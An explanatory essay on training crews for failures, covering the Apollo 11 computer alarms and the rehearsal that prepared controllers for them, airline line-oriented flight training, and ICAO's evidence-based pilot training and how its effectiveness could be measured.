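In that position, the electronics that reported the antenna's direction to the computer could go badly wrong. They compared two electrical signals that each alternated 800 times a second. The specification required the signals to have the same frequency but not to peak at the same time. The offset between them depended on when the computer was powered up and began sending its synchronising signal. At some offsets, the comparison corresponded to no angle, and the electronics kept sending corrections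 at their maximum rate without settling on one.

Each correction took one memory cycle of the computer, which lasted 11.72 microseconds. The antenna had two angles, and each could produce 6,400 corrections a second. The share of the computer's time that this used up was therefore

2 × 6,400 × 0.00001172 ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

Engineers at Grumman, which built the lunar module, later found in tests that the corrections paused briefly even in the worst case. They put the maximum loss at 13.36%.

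MIT had designed the landing software to tolerate an unexplained loss of about 10% of the computer's time. Eyles puts the computer's spare time at more than 15% early in the descent, perhaps 13% once it was processing landing radar data, and 10% or less if an astronaut also called up a certain display. With 10% to spare and 13% lost, the computer had about 2.06 seconds of work to do in every two seconds. It couldn't keep up, so copies of SERVICER accumulated.

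Popular accounts often explain this differently. Weiss (2014), in *Apollo 11*, says that the computer had switched from a two-second to a one-second reporting cycle, but according to the MIT letter, SERVICER ran on a fixed two-second cycle. Also according to the letter, the cause could not have been too many different jobs. Only eight different jobs could run during the landing, and only three of those needed a VAC area, so several copies of the same job must have been in progress.

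Engineers had found the mismatch between the signals while testing an earlier lunar module, LM-3, and documented it, but nobody corrected it. One of them, George Silver, was watching the landing on television at home when he heard the alarms and remembered the test. After the team in Cambridge did some more analysis, he reached MIT's representatives in Houston on the morning of 21 July, less than an hour before the astronauts were due to take off from the Moon.

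For the rehearsal, the trainers had invented a cause for the alarm and restart, so the controllers studied what the alarm meant for the landing and had no reason to look at the rendezvous radar. The simulators would not have shown them the fault anyway, because none reproduced the connection between the radar and the computer accurately enough. The MIT letter states that MIT's software tests would have detected the overload if its simulator had included the radar's spurious signals, and that hardware engineers could have prevented the alarms by reading through the crew's checklist. Its remedies included regular "what if" sessions between hardware and software staff, because some people had known about the radar and others about the effect of losing 15% of computer time, but the two groups had never discussed it.

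### Five alarms on the way down

The first alarm came 316 seconds after the descent engine lit, at roughly 34,000 feet. Aldrin had called up the extra display 12 seconds earlier. When the alarm came, he requested the code and got 1202. The programmers listening in Cambridge knew at once that the computer had run out of core sets, but events were moving too fast for them to advise Houston. Armstrong asked for "a reading on the 1202 program alarm".

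Bales asked Garman what the alarm was. Garman looked at his list and saw that the landing could continue as long as the alarm did not recur too often. Russ Larson, an MIT engineer beside him, gave a thumbs-up because, he said later, he was too scared to speak. Bales then called "go", and the astronaut who spoke to the crew passed it on about half a minute after the alarm.

The restart had dropped Aldrin's display, which reduced the computer's load. He called the display up again, and ten seconds later a second 1202 alarm appeared. Aldrin noticed the connection himself. Without the display, the computer could just handle the load, and no more alarms occurred during this phase. Shortly afterwards the engine throttled down on time, a good sign that the guidance was working.

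At about 7,400 feet, the software began a new phase in which the crew could choose a different landing spot. The extra calculations left less than 10% of the computer's time to spare, even without the display. A restart could still clear away the unfinished copies of SERVICER, but there was no optional work left for it to drop. The computer showed a 1201 alarm at 552 seconds, then a 1202 at 578 and another at 594. Garman recalled yelling "Same type!" to Bales, who yelled it on. The last alarm came at 770 feet. Soon afterward, Armstrong took manual control of the spacecraft's attitude, which eased the load on the computer.

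Garman explained his first "go" to Weiss in terms close to what Koos had said in the debriefing. Garman said that an engineer always looks for a "second cue", and the spacecraft was not tumbling or showing any other sign of trouble. The controllers had evidently learned more from the rehearsal than the meaning of one alarm code, and they applied it to a 1201 as readily as to a 1202.

The alarms still distracted the crew despite this preparation. Armstrong said afterwards that he would normally have been studying the landing site at this stage, but he and Aldrin kept most of their attention inside the cabin, clearing the alarms and making sure that they still had adequate control. He said this was why they hadn't worked out where they were going to land. When he did look outside, the computer was taking them to a spot just short of a large crater surrounded by rocks, so he had to fly on over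 the crater.

### Would the landing have failed without the rehearsal?

Monash Lens calls it "almost certain" that Apollo 11 would have aborted if Koos had not inserted the alarm. NASA's obituary of Garman also says that his preparation prevented an abort. Garman was more cautious in the oral history, where he said that if Bales had called for an abort, the crew "might well have aborted".

There is good evidence for the stronger view. A couple of weeks earlier, the same guidance officer had aborted over a similar alarm because he did not understand it. On 20 July he understood the cause no better, since nobody in Houston knew about the radar. If Monash Lens is right that he and Garman had identified the overload during the rehearsal and still aborted, knowing what the alarm meant would not have been enough to save the landing. They needed a decision, made beforehand, that the landing could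 continue during an overload as long as the spacecraft was flying properly. Without the rehearsal, probably nobody would have asked for that decision, because the experts believed the alarm would never appear.

People other than Bales could also have saved the landing. Larson knew the software, and Garman, if he did help devise the simulated error, knew about restarts before the rehearsal. Purdue University's *Stephen Bales, 26 year old Guido for Apollo 11* quotes Michael Collins, who had a checklist in the command module that explained 1202 as an "executive overflow", though Houston answered before he could find the entry. The same page quotes a crew member who thought the problem might have caused an abort but for "a man on the ground who really knew his job". Armstrong was also judging for himself whether he had enough control to continue.

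A slow answer from Houston would not necessarily have led to an abort. The crew flew on for half a minute after the first alarm without an answer, and the guidance kept working. Without the list, Bales might have taken longer, watched the trajectory and reached the same conclusion. He would have had much less time to do so during the last three alarms, which came within 42 seconds of each other and close to the ground.

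The rehearsal probably made an abort much less likely. Garman's "might well have" is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports. "Almost certain" is too strong because an abort depended on what several people would have done under pressure. If the landing had been aborted, NASA would probably have lost the landing but not the crew. Bales thought the astronauts could most likely have got back to the command module, at least from a higher altitude.

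The successful landing doesn't prove that "go" was a safe call. Bales could not have known at the time that the drain on the computer had an upper limit, because Grumman established that only afterwards. Under the rule on his list, he was to worry if the alarm came too often. Neither Garman nor Eyles gives a number for "too often", but three restarts in 42 seconds must have been getting close to it. Bales told Burland that he had followed the rules as best he knew them and that there was no guarantee nothing else would happen. He also said that "we would have had a big mess" if the crew had not gone over to manual control.

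## The airline case for rehearsing a whole flight

Koos was preparing one team for one landing, whereas an airline has to prepare all its pilots for thousands of ordinary flights without knowing which will go wrong, and it has each pilot in the simulator for only a few hours at a time. Until the late 1970s, airlines mostly spent those hours on separate manoeuvres. In line-oriented flight training (LOFT), a crew instead flies a simulated trip and has to deal with any problem and its consequences until it has solved the problem or landed. The main argument for LOFT is that what a crew does after a minor fault can make it dangerous. An instructor can't see this happen if the exercise stops once the crew has dealt with the fault.

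### Training by manoeuvre

US regulations required a fixed package of manoeuvres, such as steep turns and approaches to a stall. In an approach to a stall, the pilot slows the aircraft until the wings are about to lose their lift and then recovers. The examiner judged the outcome of each manoeuvre before the pilot flew the next. Because the package was fixed, pilots could know which manoeuvres were coming.

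This kind of training lets a pilot repeat a bad recovery until it is good, and makes it easy to compare two pilots who fly the same manoeuvre. But *Line Operational Simulations* (1994), a design paper from the US airlines' trade association, the ATA, argues that the training covers only some of the skills a pilot needs. It attributes at least 70% of airline accidents and incidents over the previous 20 years to weaknesses in crew coordination, workload management and decision making. Cliff Lawson, a training coordinator at United Airlines, says in NASA's *Airline Crew Training* that the vast majority of accidents and incidents were happening in aircraft that could still fly.

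The 70% figure suggests where training was lacking, but it doesn't show that rehearsing whole flights would have prevented the accidents. It may also partly reflect the success of the old method. If pilots drill engine failures thoroughly, few will crash for lack of that skill, and most of the remaining accidents will have other causes.

### A research method that crews found instructive

NASA's researchers came to LOFT more or less by accident. In 1975 and early 1976, Pat Ruffell Smith and his colleagues put volunteer airline crews through detailed simulated trips to study human error in realistic but repeatable conditions. *A simulator study of the interaction of pilot workload with errors, vigilance, and decisions* (Ruffell Smith, 1979) compared two levels of workload and recorded the crews' actions, the aircraft's flight data and the pilots' heart rates. Crews made more errors on average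 under the higher workload, but the number varied greatly from crew to crew. The increase was unrelated to any rise in heart rate, but it was associated with the crews' vigilance and the number of days since their last flight.

John Lauber, who worked on the study, writes in *Issues Related to Line-Oriented Flight Training* that a large proportion of the errors seemed to involve poor use of the people and information available. Crews told the researchers, who had not set out to train anyone, that the sessions were excellent training. One captain, who had always believed he should take the controls in an emergency, learned that it is sometimes better to let the copilot fly so that the captain can attend to more pressing matters.

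Northwest Airlines had meanwhile started a similar programme. Lauber heard about it at an airline meeting in October 1976, and the two groups began to exchange data. One Northwest pilot wrote on a questionnaire that he had learned "how easy it is to compound ignorance with damned foolishness." Many others also reported that they had caused most of their difficulties themselves. These comments are good evidence that crews found the sessions instructive, though a pilot can be impressed by a lesson and still not apply it in flight.

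By 1981, United's policy of training and checking pilots as full crews was more than twenty years old. Cavanagh and Traub (1981) report in *United Airlines LOFT training* that the airline got permission to include 90 minutes of LOFT in its recurrent training. It occasionally simulated the incapacitation of a crew member, as the Mercury supervisors had done with simulated heart attacks, and learned which crew member was hardest to replace.

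In 1981 NASA held a workshop for airlines to agree on practical guidelines for LOFT. To prepare, Lauber and his colleague Clay Foushee visited airline training centres and found that they ran LOFT in very different ways. Some instructors had only a loose outline and had to decide for themselves what would go wrong and when. Others followed several pages of script that set out every problem, radio frequency and expected action along a timeline. The workshop's four groups dealt with designing scenarios, running them, debriefing crews and training instructors.

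### Building a scenario

The FAA took much of its 2015 guidance from ATA's paper, so the two describe nearly the same method. The designers begin by choosing objectives for the crew to practise. Some are technical, such as de-icing the aircraft or landing with an engine out. Others concern crew resource management (CRM), which means making good use of all available people, equipment and information. The designers then look for real incidents that demanded those skills, often in the airline's own safety reports.

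They build event sets from these incidents. Each set has a trigger, supporting events (usually the normal work of that phase of the flight) and sometimes distracters.

The FAA's sample scenario is a winter flight out of Seattle, divided into eight event sets. Before departure, the crew has to plan the de-icing and choose another airport in case it has to land soon after take-off. One engine starts only on the second attempt. The aircraft is close to the weight limit for a short runway, and the ground rises rapidly to the south. During the cruise, an engine has a severe compressor stall, a breakdown in the airflow through it. The crew has to recognise that it can't return to Seattle, work out the time and distance to Eugene, and land there on one engine.

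Lauber would call the failed start a simple problem, because the crew can forget about it once the engine is running. The compressor stall is complex, because its consequences last for the rest of the flight. The FAA and ATA recommend limiting the number of simple problems, since several small faults in a row before take-off remind the crew that it is in a simulator and require little cooperation. A checklist can fix some problems but only help the crew manage others, and some problems have no checklist. ATA gives the example of a crew that has lost its flight controls and has to steer by varying engine thrust.

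Designers also try to control the difficulty. One airline scores each event from 1, for an event such as a normal descent, to 5, for wind shear or a landing on water. It adds up the scores and swaps events if the total falls outside an acceptable range, for example 35 to 45. This measure is crude because two simultaneous moderate problems may be harder than one severe one. The aim is to avoid overwhelming the crew, as in the Apollo simulations, where every problem had to have a solution, although a good LOFT problem has several reasonable solutions.

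Before the airline adopts a scenario, at least two crews fly it and rate which behaviours matter in each event set. The FAA says their ratings quite often differ from those of the experts.

Much of the remaining work goes into making the session realistic. The crew gets the flight plan, weather reports, loading figures and maintenance log it would get for a real trip. This paperwork matters because crews deal with 40% of a flight's risks before take-off, according to audits of real flights cited by the FAA. During the flight, the instructor speaks to the crew only in a role, such as controller or flight attendant. In Ruffell Smith's study, the researchers also played recordings of other aircraft's radio calls. Crews sometimes asked whether a call was for them, even though the recorded voices clearly differed from the controller's.

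Scripts may also include quiet periods. These use expensive simulator time, but a crew that meets a new problem every few minutes never has to stay alert when nothing seems to be happening, or decide how to use a quiet half hour.

### A minor electrical fault on a Boeing 727

Lauber and Foushee watched a Boeing 727 crew of a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer turn a manageable fault into what Lauber calls "a great mess". The fault was the loss of the No. 1 AC bus, one of the main lines that distribute alternating current to the aircraft's equipment. The fault and the crew's mistakes come from Lauber's account, but the times, the radio calls and the trouble in the cabin are invented here to show how such a session might run.

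| Minute | What the script contains | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The controller approves the push-back from the gate | Starts the engines and taxis out |
| 15 | Take-off, then several changes of heading from the controller | The first officer flies and the captain works the radio |
| 24 | Trigger: the No. 1 AC bus fails | Diagnoses the failure correctly and takes the immediate steps |
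| 28 | Distracter: a flight attendant reports a fight in the cabin | Deals with the fight; nobody looks up what else has lost power |
| 35 | Half an hour of uneventful cruise | Continues to the destination |
| 68 | The controller guides the aircraft towards the runway | Selects flaps, sees no movement on the indicators and decides that the main flap system has failed |
| 70 | Nothing new | Uses the alternate flap system and waits for the indicators to move |
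| 74 | Nothing new | The captain notices how much power the aircraft needs and concludes that the flaps are fully down |
| 80 | The controller clears the aircraft to land | Gets things sorted out and lands |

Flaps are panels that extend from the wings so that the aircraft can fly more slowly. They also add drag, so the aircraft needs more engine power. The main flap system on the 727 worked, but its position indicators got their power from the failed bus. The crew had forgotten this and did not check the book. A crew that doesn't know its flaps are fully down may set too little power and lose speed close to the ground.

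The script contained only the electrical failure. The crew mistakenly believed the flaps had failed too, because of something it had neglected to do 40 minutes earlier. In a test of isolated manoeuvres, the instructor would have failed the electrical bus, seen a correct diagnosis and given the crew a good mark. Such a test would have missed the later mistake, which is a strong argument for making crews fly the rest of the trip.

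In such a script, the designers fix the weather, the aircraft's condition, the trigger and most of what the controllers and cabin staff say. The crew decides who flies, whether to consult the manual, and where to land. Another crew might look up the lost instruments and have an easy approach, or turn back at minute 30. ATA wants scripts to let crews "play out their hand" to a logical conclusion, so the instructor also needs charts, weather and radio calls for the more likely diversions. Lauber warns that somebody will still make a decision the designers did not anticipate.

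The instructor also has to keep quiet. Lauber and Foushee saw some instructors who could not resist pointing out a mistake or making a suggestion. Every hint reminds the crew that the flight isn't real. On the 727, a hint about the indicators at minute 68 would also have kept the crew from seeing the consequences of its oversight.

### When the instructor may stop the flight

The FAA doesn't let instructors interrupt recurrent LOFT, except to speed up an uneventful cruise. In LOFT for pilots who are qualifying on an aircraft, the instructor may stop the flight in extreme cases, if the pilots are clearly learning the wrong thing. In special purpose operational training (SPOT), the instructor can stop to teach, and can use part of a flight or part of a crew. SPOT suits new equipment or a single difficult phase of flight, but an airline can't substitute it for the required LOFT.

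A line operational evaluation runs without interruption, like LOFT, but the evaluator grades the crew against criteria that the designers have set for each event set. The designers originally meant evaluators to give each event set a single grade, but airlines found this awkward and now grade each phase of the flight instead. One drawback is that the marks alone don't link a mistake in one phase to its consequences in another, though a sensible evaluator would see the connection. The crew in the 727 session, for example, might get good marks for the climb and cruise, when it failed to check the book, and poor marks for the approach, when the consequences appeared.

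Lauber remembers a sometimes heated argument about training and checking at a seminar for FAA inspectors in about 1977. He believed that a session flown only as a check loses much of its training value, but he accepted that someone has to decide whether the crew has performed acceptably. The FAA's answer is to call LOFT "no-jeopardy" training, which nobody passes or fails. But a pilot who shows a weakness needs further training to correct it before returning to line flights. Pilots presumably know this, so training and checking are less separate than the name implies.

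### Letting the crew run the debriefing

The Apollo supervisors told their trainees what they had done wrong, but the FAA advises LOFT instructors to let the crew speak first and to guide the discussion with questions and, if possible, a recording of the flight. It argues that crews are often harder on themselves than an instructor would be, and that their self-criticism is often more effective. A crew that can review its own performance may also keep doing so on real flights, where there is no instructor. An instructor might ask the 727 crew when they could first have known that the flap indicators would not work. To answer, the pilots would have to think back to the climb and find their oversight themselves.

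Several airline training departments asked how well these debriefings worked, which led to a NASA study by Dismukes, Jobe and McDonnell (1997), *LOFT Debriefings*. The researchers analysed 36 debriefings at five US airlines and developed rating scales, the Debriefing Assessment Battery, for the instructor's technique and the crew's participation. *LOFT Debriefings* reports that raters could use the scales reliably and that the ratings agreed closely with more descriptive measures of what instructors and crews did.

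Instructors varied greatly in their skill at drawing out the crews. Dismukes and colleagues conclude that a good facilitator can get crews to take part more fully and analyse their own performance in more depth. Crews are meant to lead the discussion, and although these crews were responsive, they did not actively lead it. The researchers recommended more practical training for instructors, and McDonnell, Jobe and Dismukes (1997) offer advice in the manual *Facilitating LOS Debriefings*, drawing on the study's data, their own impressions and the experience of instructors.

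These results cover only the debriefings, so they don't show that crews who analysed themselves more deeply flew better afterwards. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a talkative crew can make an instructor look skilful.

### Leaked scripts and uneven instructors

Pilots tell each other about the scenarios, and a crew that knows which failure is coming will get little practice at recognising it. The FAA acknowledges that many pilots who don't know the scenario are still hypervigilant in the simulator, because they expect the sort of event that would surprise them on a real flight. It tells airlines to update their scenarios at least once a year and normally not to give a pilot the same one twice. The instructor can also change the airports during the session or choose one of three electrical failures of similar difficulty.

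A more elaborate remedy is to write two scenarios, A and B, so that the aircraft is in the same configuration at the start and end of each matching event set. The instructor can then switch between them after any event set. If each scenario has six event sets, there are two choices for each of the six, which gives

2⁶ = 64 different flights

from only 12 event sets. But this number exaggerates the variety. A pilot who has heard about both scenarios knows that each phase of the flight will bring one of two things. The method also fits badly with complex problems. If an engine has failed in A but not in B, the instructor can't switch from one to the other without the engine mysteriously recovering. The designers have to put the same lasting failure into both scenarios or limit the switching. How much harm predictability does is a matter for experiments on surprise.

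Instructors differ too, and the FAA tries to reduce the differences by having them look for specific behaviours. An evaluator checks whether the first officer passed on the correct weight and balance figures at the right time, rather than judging whether he or she "communicates well". The FAA says that evaluators trained in this way grade CRM as consistently as technical skills, though it gives no figures. Specific criteria probably make grades fairer, but they help less with mistakes that nobody expected. Griffith's question about why the controllers had left the lunar module powered up would not have been on a grade sheet. A shared script may not be enough either, because the debriefing study suggests that crews flying the same scenario can still have very different discussions afterwards.

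### What does not fit into four hours

US rules require line-oriented flight training (LOFT) to last at least four hours, including cockpit preparation, and to include at least two legs. Because the flights run largely in real time, each session can fit only a few serious problems. Even over a whole career, a pilot will meet only a small share of the possible failures this way.

One reply is that LOFT isn't meant to cover every failure. The 727 crew could learn to check what else a failure has disabled, which would help after a hydraulic leak as well as an electrical fault. The small number of scenarios is defensible if habits learned with one failure carry over to others, but a serious weakness if they mostly don't.

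LOFT also leaves less time to practise difficult flying. When Lauber was writing, it took up all but 40 minutes of a standard four-hour session. Airline pilots should never have to approach a stall on a normal trip, so a realistic trip gives them little practice at recovering from one. Lauber saw a good case for keeping some of the old manoeuvre training. The FAA now requires stall-prevention training before, during or after each recurrent LOFT scenario, and it wants instructors to tell crews that good CRM cannot make up for poor flying.

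In *The Comprehensive LOFT*, Barshi (2019) writes that most US airlines include a single LOFT session at the end of a course that otherwise still consists of disconnected manoeuvres. He argues that all training should resemble line flying. Some manoeuvres could fit into a realistic trip. For example, a crew might approach a stall because it failed to notice its speed falling, as could have happened on the 727, and the pilots would then have to recognise the danger as well as recover from it. But a pilot who recovers badly needs several more attempts straight away, which are hard to provide without stopping the flight.

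## The case for choosing scenarios from accident and flight data

A four-hour simulator session has time for only a few serious problems, so an airline has to choose which to include. In evidence-based training (EBT), it bases the choice on records of accidents, incidents, ordinary flights and earlier training. It then uses the chosen problems to build competencies, which are general abilities, such as problem solving or workload management, that help in many different emergencies. Airlines, manufacturers, regulators and pilots' associations began developing the method after a meeting in 2007. The standard account is the *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013), which ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, wrote for national regulators and airlines.

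### Why the old drills no longer fit

Regulators based the mandatory drills largely on the losses of early jets, and assumed that repeating an event in training was enough to deal with the risk. When new kinds of accident happened, they added new events. Recurrent training filled up, and airlines treated it as a list of items to tick off.

Meanwhile, aircraft became much more reliable, and many accidents now involved aircraft that were working properly. ICAO gives the example of controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Poor situational awareness almost always contributes, and engine-failure drills do not correct it.

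The next premise is that nobody can foresee every plausible accident, and that the next one may be completely unexpected. In *Pilot training review*, a study for the UK Civil Aviation Authority, Fletcher (2017) likewise found that it was becoming impossible to train pilots for every eventuality in a modern cockpit.

ICAO concludes from this that airlines should use data to pick the most relevant threats and use each scenario to develop competencies. A pilot who masters a limited number of competencies should then be able to manage situations that the training did not cover.

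The premises are plausible, but they only show that a fixed list of drills is inadequate. The conclusion, like the case for LOFT, also assumes that skills carry over from one emergency to another. Its two halves are slightly at odds, because if competencies carried over perfectly, it would hardly matter which scenarios an airline used, and there would be little point in analysing millions of flights to choose them. EBT makes most sense if competencies carry over partly, since with no carry-over the value of the training would depend entirely on the choice of scenarios.

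### From the data to a list of topics

The working group listed threats (problems outside the crew's control, such as ice) and errors (the crew's own mistakes) for each of eight phases of flight. Pilots experienced in operations and training then scored each threat and error in three ways.

| Score | Likelihood that a pilot will have to deal with it | Most likely outcome for an untrained pilot | Benefit of training |
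|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in a career or less | Negligible | Does not reduce the severity |
| 2 | A few times in a career | Slightly smaller safety margin | Improves how the pilot manages the event |
| 3 | Once every three to five years | Safety compromised | Lack of training compromises safety |
| 4 | About once a year | Aircraft damage or injury | Safe outcome unlikely without training |
| 5 | More than once a year | Significant damage or deaths | Essential for understanding and coping |

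For each generation of aircraft, an item stayed on the list if it passed any of these tests:

1. The product of all three scores was above the median, and the training benefit was at least 3.
2. The product of likelihood and severity was above the median.
3. The training benefit was at least 4.

In an invented example, pilots score the loss of all engines at 1 for likelihood, 5 for severity and 4 for training benefit. The product of all three scores is 20, and likelihood times severity is 5. If the medians for these products are 24 and 9, the engine loss does not pass the first two tests but passes the third. The Apollo supervisors rarely asked how probable a failure was. EBT takes likelihood into account, but it can still keep an improbable failure if training makes enough difference.

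The likelihood scale also gives rare events more weight than their frequency alone would. Over a 30-year career, an event that happens every year is 30 times as frequent as one that happens once, but it scores only four times as high. The severity score assumes an untrained pilot, so a failure is not removed from the list just because training has stopped it from causing accidents.

These scores are still expert opinions. According to the *Data Report for Evidence-Based Training Amendment (2021)* from IATA, the airlines' international trade association, the final results of the original 2014 data report did not include the survey. The working group based its priorities mainly on two other bodies of evidence.

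One study covered more than 3,000 accidents and incidents from 1962 to 2010, taken from the database of the US accident investigators. Analysts identified the threats and errors in each case and the competencies in which the crew had been weak. They also judged whether better training could have prevented the event or made it less severe. This last judgement is the least reliable part of the study, because it is easy to see after an accident what the crew should have practised.

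The other was the Evidence Table, a collection of findings from many sources. The most important was a report on about 10,000 ordinary flights during which an observer in the cockpit noted threats, errors and how the crew dealt with them. Airlines also supplied recorder data from over 3 million flights. The Flight Safety Foundation, which supports EBT, says the data also included more than 1,000 pilot surveys.

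These sources make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Software that scans recorder data can find only events that somebody has defined in advance. It cannot detect that a crew flew through its assigned altitude, because that altitude changes throughout the flight. It also does not show why an event happened. An observer can often explain why, but putting observers on aircraft takes a lot of people.

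The working group then divided the results among six groups of aircraft, from first-generation jets such as the Boeing 707 to fourth-generation ones such as the Airbus A320 and Boeing 787. It rated each topic A, B or C by how often pilots should train on it. Pilots cover A topics in every training module, B topics in every second module, and C topics at least once every three years. ICAO describes the approach as cautious because the group set frequencies higher than the data suggested unless the supporting data were very strong.

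For fourth-generation jets, the A topics include bad weather, go-arounds, use of the automation and manual flying. System malfunctions in general are a B topic. Fires are only a C topic, as are engine failures practised as part of a realistic flight, but pilots still drill engine failures on take-off in every module.

IATA acknowledges that the 2014 report lacked data on fourth-generation aircraft, for which the argument about modern reliability matters most. The 2021 amendment drew mostly on third- and fourth-generation jets, and its data from 2010 to 2020 largely confirmed the earlier priorities. It recommended some changes, such as moving wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction) from C to B for fourth-generation jets. The first list seems to have been roughly right, though a check by somebody other than IATA would give more confidence.

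### One topic followed through

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is, for example, still too high or too fast when it nears the runway. The crew should then go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. An airline can program its definition of a stable approach into the software that scans flight recorder data, then count how many approaches were unstable and how often the crew landed anyway. To find out why, the airline needs observers or the pilots' own reports. An observer or pilot might report, for example, that controllers at one airport keep aircraft high for too long.

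In ICAO's matrix for fourth-generation jets, the unstable approach is an A topic. Training aims to make crews respect the limits, go around when they exceed them, and manage an aircraft that is too high and too fast. The matrix contains five scenario elements for this topic, and a competency map marks the abilities that matter most in each.

| Scenario element | Competencies marked |
|---|---|
| Controllers or terrain force a steep, fast descent, but the crew can still stabilise the approach | Procedures; flight path by automation; situation awareness |
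| The same, but the approach becomes unstable and the crew has to go around | Procedures; flight path by automation; situation awareness |
| Turbulence, gusts and shifting crosswinds | Flight path by manual control; problem solving and decision making; situation awareness |
| An unreported tailwind that increases close to the runway | Procedures; communication; problem solving and decision making; situation awareness |
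| Crosswinds within and beyond the aircraft's limits | Procedures; flight path by manual control; problem solving and decision making |

Two of the framework's competencies, "leadership and teamwork" and "workload management", are not in the table, so an airline has to combine this topic with others to cover all eight. The current framework adds a ninth, "application of knowledge". Each competency has a list of behaviours that an instructor can observe. For situation awareness, these include tracking time and fuel and anticipating what could happen next.

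ICAO marks a competency if it is critical to success or if weakness in it is the most likely root cause of failure. Some of the marks are debatable. In the second scenario, the crew has to abandon a landing, which seems to require a decision, yet the map leaves decision making unmarked. The topic comes from data, but marking the competencies relies on experts' judgement, much as Apollo's cases did.

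### What happens in a module

ICAO's model programme gives each pilot 48 hours in the simulator over three years, divided into eight-hour modules held every six months. Each module normally has three phases.

In the evaluation, the crew flies a realistic trip containing one or two of the A topics. As in LOFT, the instructor normally gives no help. The instructor looks for the root cause of any weakness. If a crew arrives too high and too fast, the cause might be clumsy handling, or neither pilot might have noticed which mode the autopilot was in. More practice at steep descents would help only with the clumsy handling.

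In manoeuvres training, pilots practise demanding tasks such as a rejected take-off or a go-around with one engine failed. The instructor coaches them and repeatedly resets the aircraft to the start of the manoeuvre until they fly the critical part properly. This provides the immediate repetition that LOFT lacks.

**Scenario-based training** is the longest phase. The crew flies realistic scenarios again, but the instructor may now stop the flight to teach, and concentrates on the crew's weak competencies from the evaluation. The instructor can also take one pilot's seat and make scripted mistakes, such as selecting the wrong autopilot mode or flying an unstable approach, so that the other pilot has to notice and intervene.

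A pilot who is still below standard in any competency at the end has to stop flying passengers until further training puts this right.

ICAO lets airlines group malfunctions by the demands they place on the crew, so that pilots don't have to practise every one. The five groups are those that require an immediate response, require a complex procedure, make the aircraft hard to control, disable important instruments, or, like a fuel leak, have consequences that the crew must manage for a long time. An airline can treat a pilot who handles one malfunction as proficient in handling the others in its group. Each pilot should face at least one malfunction from every group each year.

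This grouping makes the training feasible, but it assumes that practice on one malfunction carries over to others in the same group. Loss of cabin pressure at high altitude and brake failure on landing, for instance, both need an immediate response but have little else in common. Pilots still have to study, in a classroom or a simpler device, the procedures for malfunctions they don't practice in the simulator. Experiments on unexpected events can test whether the practice carries over.

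The programme described so far is the baseline version. An airline can adopt it almost ready-made, but has to adapt the scenarios to its aircraft and routes and set up a grading system. In an enhanced programme, the airline keeps the same competencies but also adjusts the topics using its own flight data, safety reports and training results. If its recorders show many unstable approaches at one mountain airport, the airline can build a scenario around that airport. ICAO expects more from the enhanced version, but warns airlines to change the recommended priorities only when they have compelling data.

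### The rules

ICAO's manual is guidance, so each national regulator decides whether an airline may replace its existing training with evidence-based training (EBT). ICAO advises airlines to expect a trial before approval. Airlines can also start gradually, for example by using EBT for part of their training while keeping the traditional licence-renewal checks.

According to IATA, the European Commission adopted requirements for baseline EBT in December 2020, and the United Arab Emirates is among the countries that accept EBT as an alternative way to meet their rules on recurrent training. In the US, airlines in the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program already collected detailed training data, some of which went into the EBT studies. ICAO allows regulators to accept a different order of phases so that EBT fits some of these existing programmes.

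IATA wrote in 2021 that a "significant number" of airlines had introduced evidence-based training (EBT) or were doing so, which is too vague to show how widely pilots train this way. IATA's practical guide, the *Evidence-Based Training Implementation Guide* (2024), is in its second edition. In August 2026, IATA was offering a second revision of that edition, together with the 2014 data report and the 2021 amendment, which uses data up to 2020.

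### What would count as evidence that it works

The evidence behind evidence-based training, including the 3 million recorded flights that supporters cite, is about what goes wrong on flights. It gives airlines good reasons to have pilots practise unstable approaches, but it doesn't show that pilots who practise them this way have fewer of them outside the simulator.

IATA states that pilots are "more competent and confident" with EBT and cope better with unexpected situations, but its explanation of the method gives no comparison alongside these claims. IATA also helped develop EBT and offers consultancy to airlines that want to introduce this kind of training, so its endorsement should count for less than a measured result. Dubois, in *New Pilot Training Approach Shows Results In Safety, Expert Says*, reports that experts are beginning to measure the benefits in operations. The headline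 attributes the safety results to an expert's assessment.

Others have pointed out how little evidence there was about training. In a 2015 literature review, Fletcher listed evaluating the effectiveness of training courses among the main gaps. An IATA white paper on competency-based training notes that safety data include very little information about training. Without that information, an airline can't easily connect what pilots did in the simulator with what they later did on a flight.

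Accidents are also too rare to provide a quick answer. Imagine an airline with 200,000 flights a year and one serious accident per million flights. It can expect two accidents in ten years. If EBT halves the risk, it can expect one. The chance of ten years without any accident is then

e⁻² ≈ 14% with the old training, and e⁻¹ ≈ 37% with EBT.

A clean decade would slightly favour EBT, but luck could easily explain it.

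Unstable approaches are a more practical measure because they are far more common than accidents, and airlines can count them from flight recorder data. ICAO recommends tracking such trends to see whether a change in training has worked. But an airline that introduces EBT may change its procedures or routes in the same year, which could also affect the trend. It would learn more by introducing EBT on one fleet first and comparing that fleet with one that still uses the old training. The boldest claim for EBT is about unknown problems, though, and this comparison would still measure only known ones.

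Instructors' grades are available much sooner, since every module produces them, and they can show an airline which competencies its pilots find hardest. They are weaker evidence that EBT improves safety, because grades can also rise when instructors become more lenient or when pilots learn which behaviours earn marks. IATA defines a competency as a dimension of performance "used to reliably predict successful performance on the job", but someone still has to check that the grades do predict it, by comparing them with how the same pilots fly on the line.

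### Events that are not in the data

Data from past flights can show which problems recur, but it contains no record of events that have never happened, so nobody could have used it to foresee the swapped wires on Apollo 6. ICAO admits that the data-based method assumes past results will predict future needs "even though the environment is constantly changing", and justifies the assumption by saying that data analysis has been very successful.

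Airlines can keep the data behind their scenarios up to date. During the COVID-19 pandemic, IATA's safety staff noticed a significant increase in unstable approaches, and in false airspeed readings on aircraft that had been in storage, caused by dirt or insects in the probes that measure airspeed. ICAO based scenarios on these problems in its guidance for a simulator refresher session. In one of them, a fault on a short flight without passengers comes and goes, as it would if insects had blocked a probe, and then becomes permanent on the approach. Most instructors would probably not have thought of this scenario in 2019. But the scenarios followed the incidents, so they could help only the crews who had not yet met the problem.

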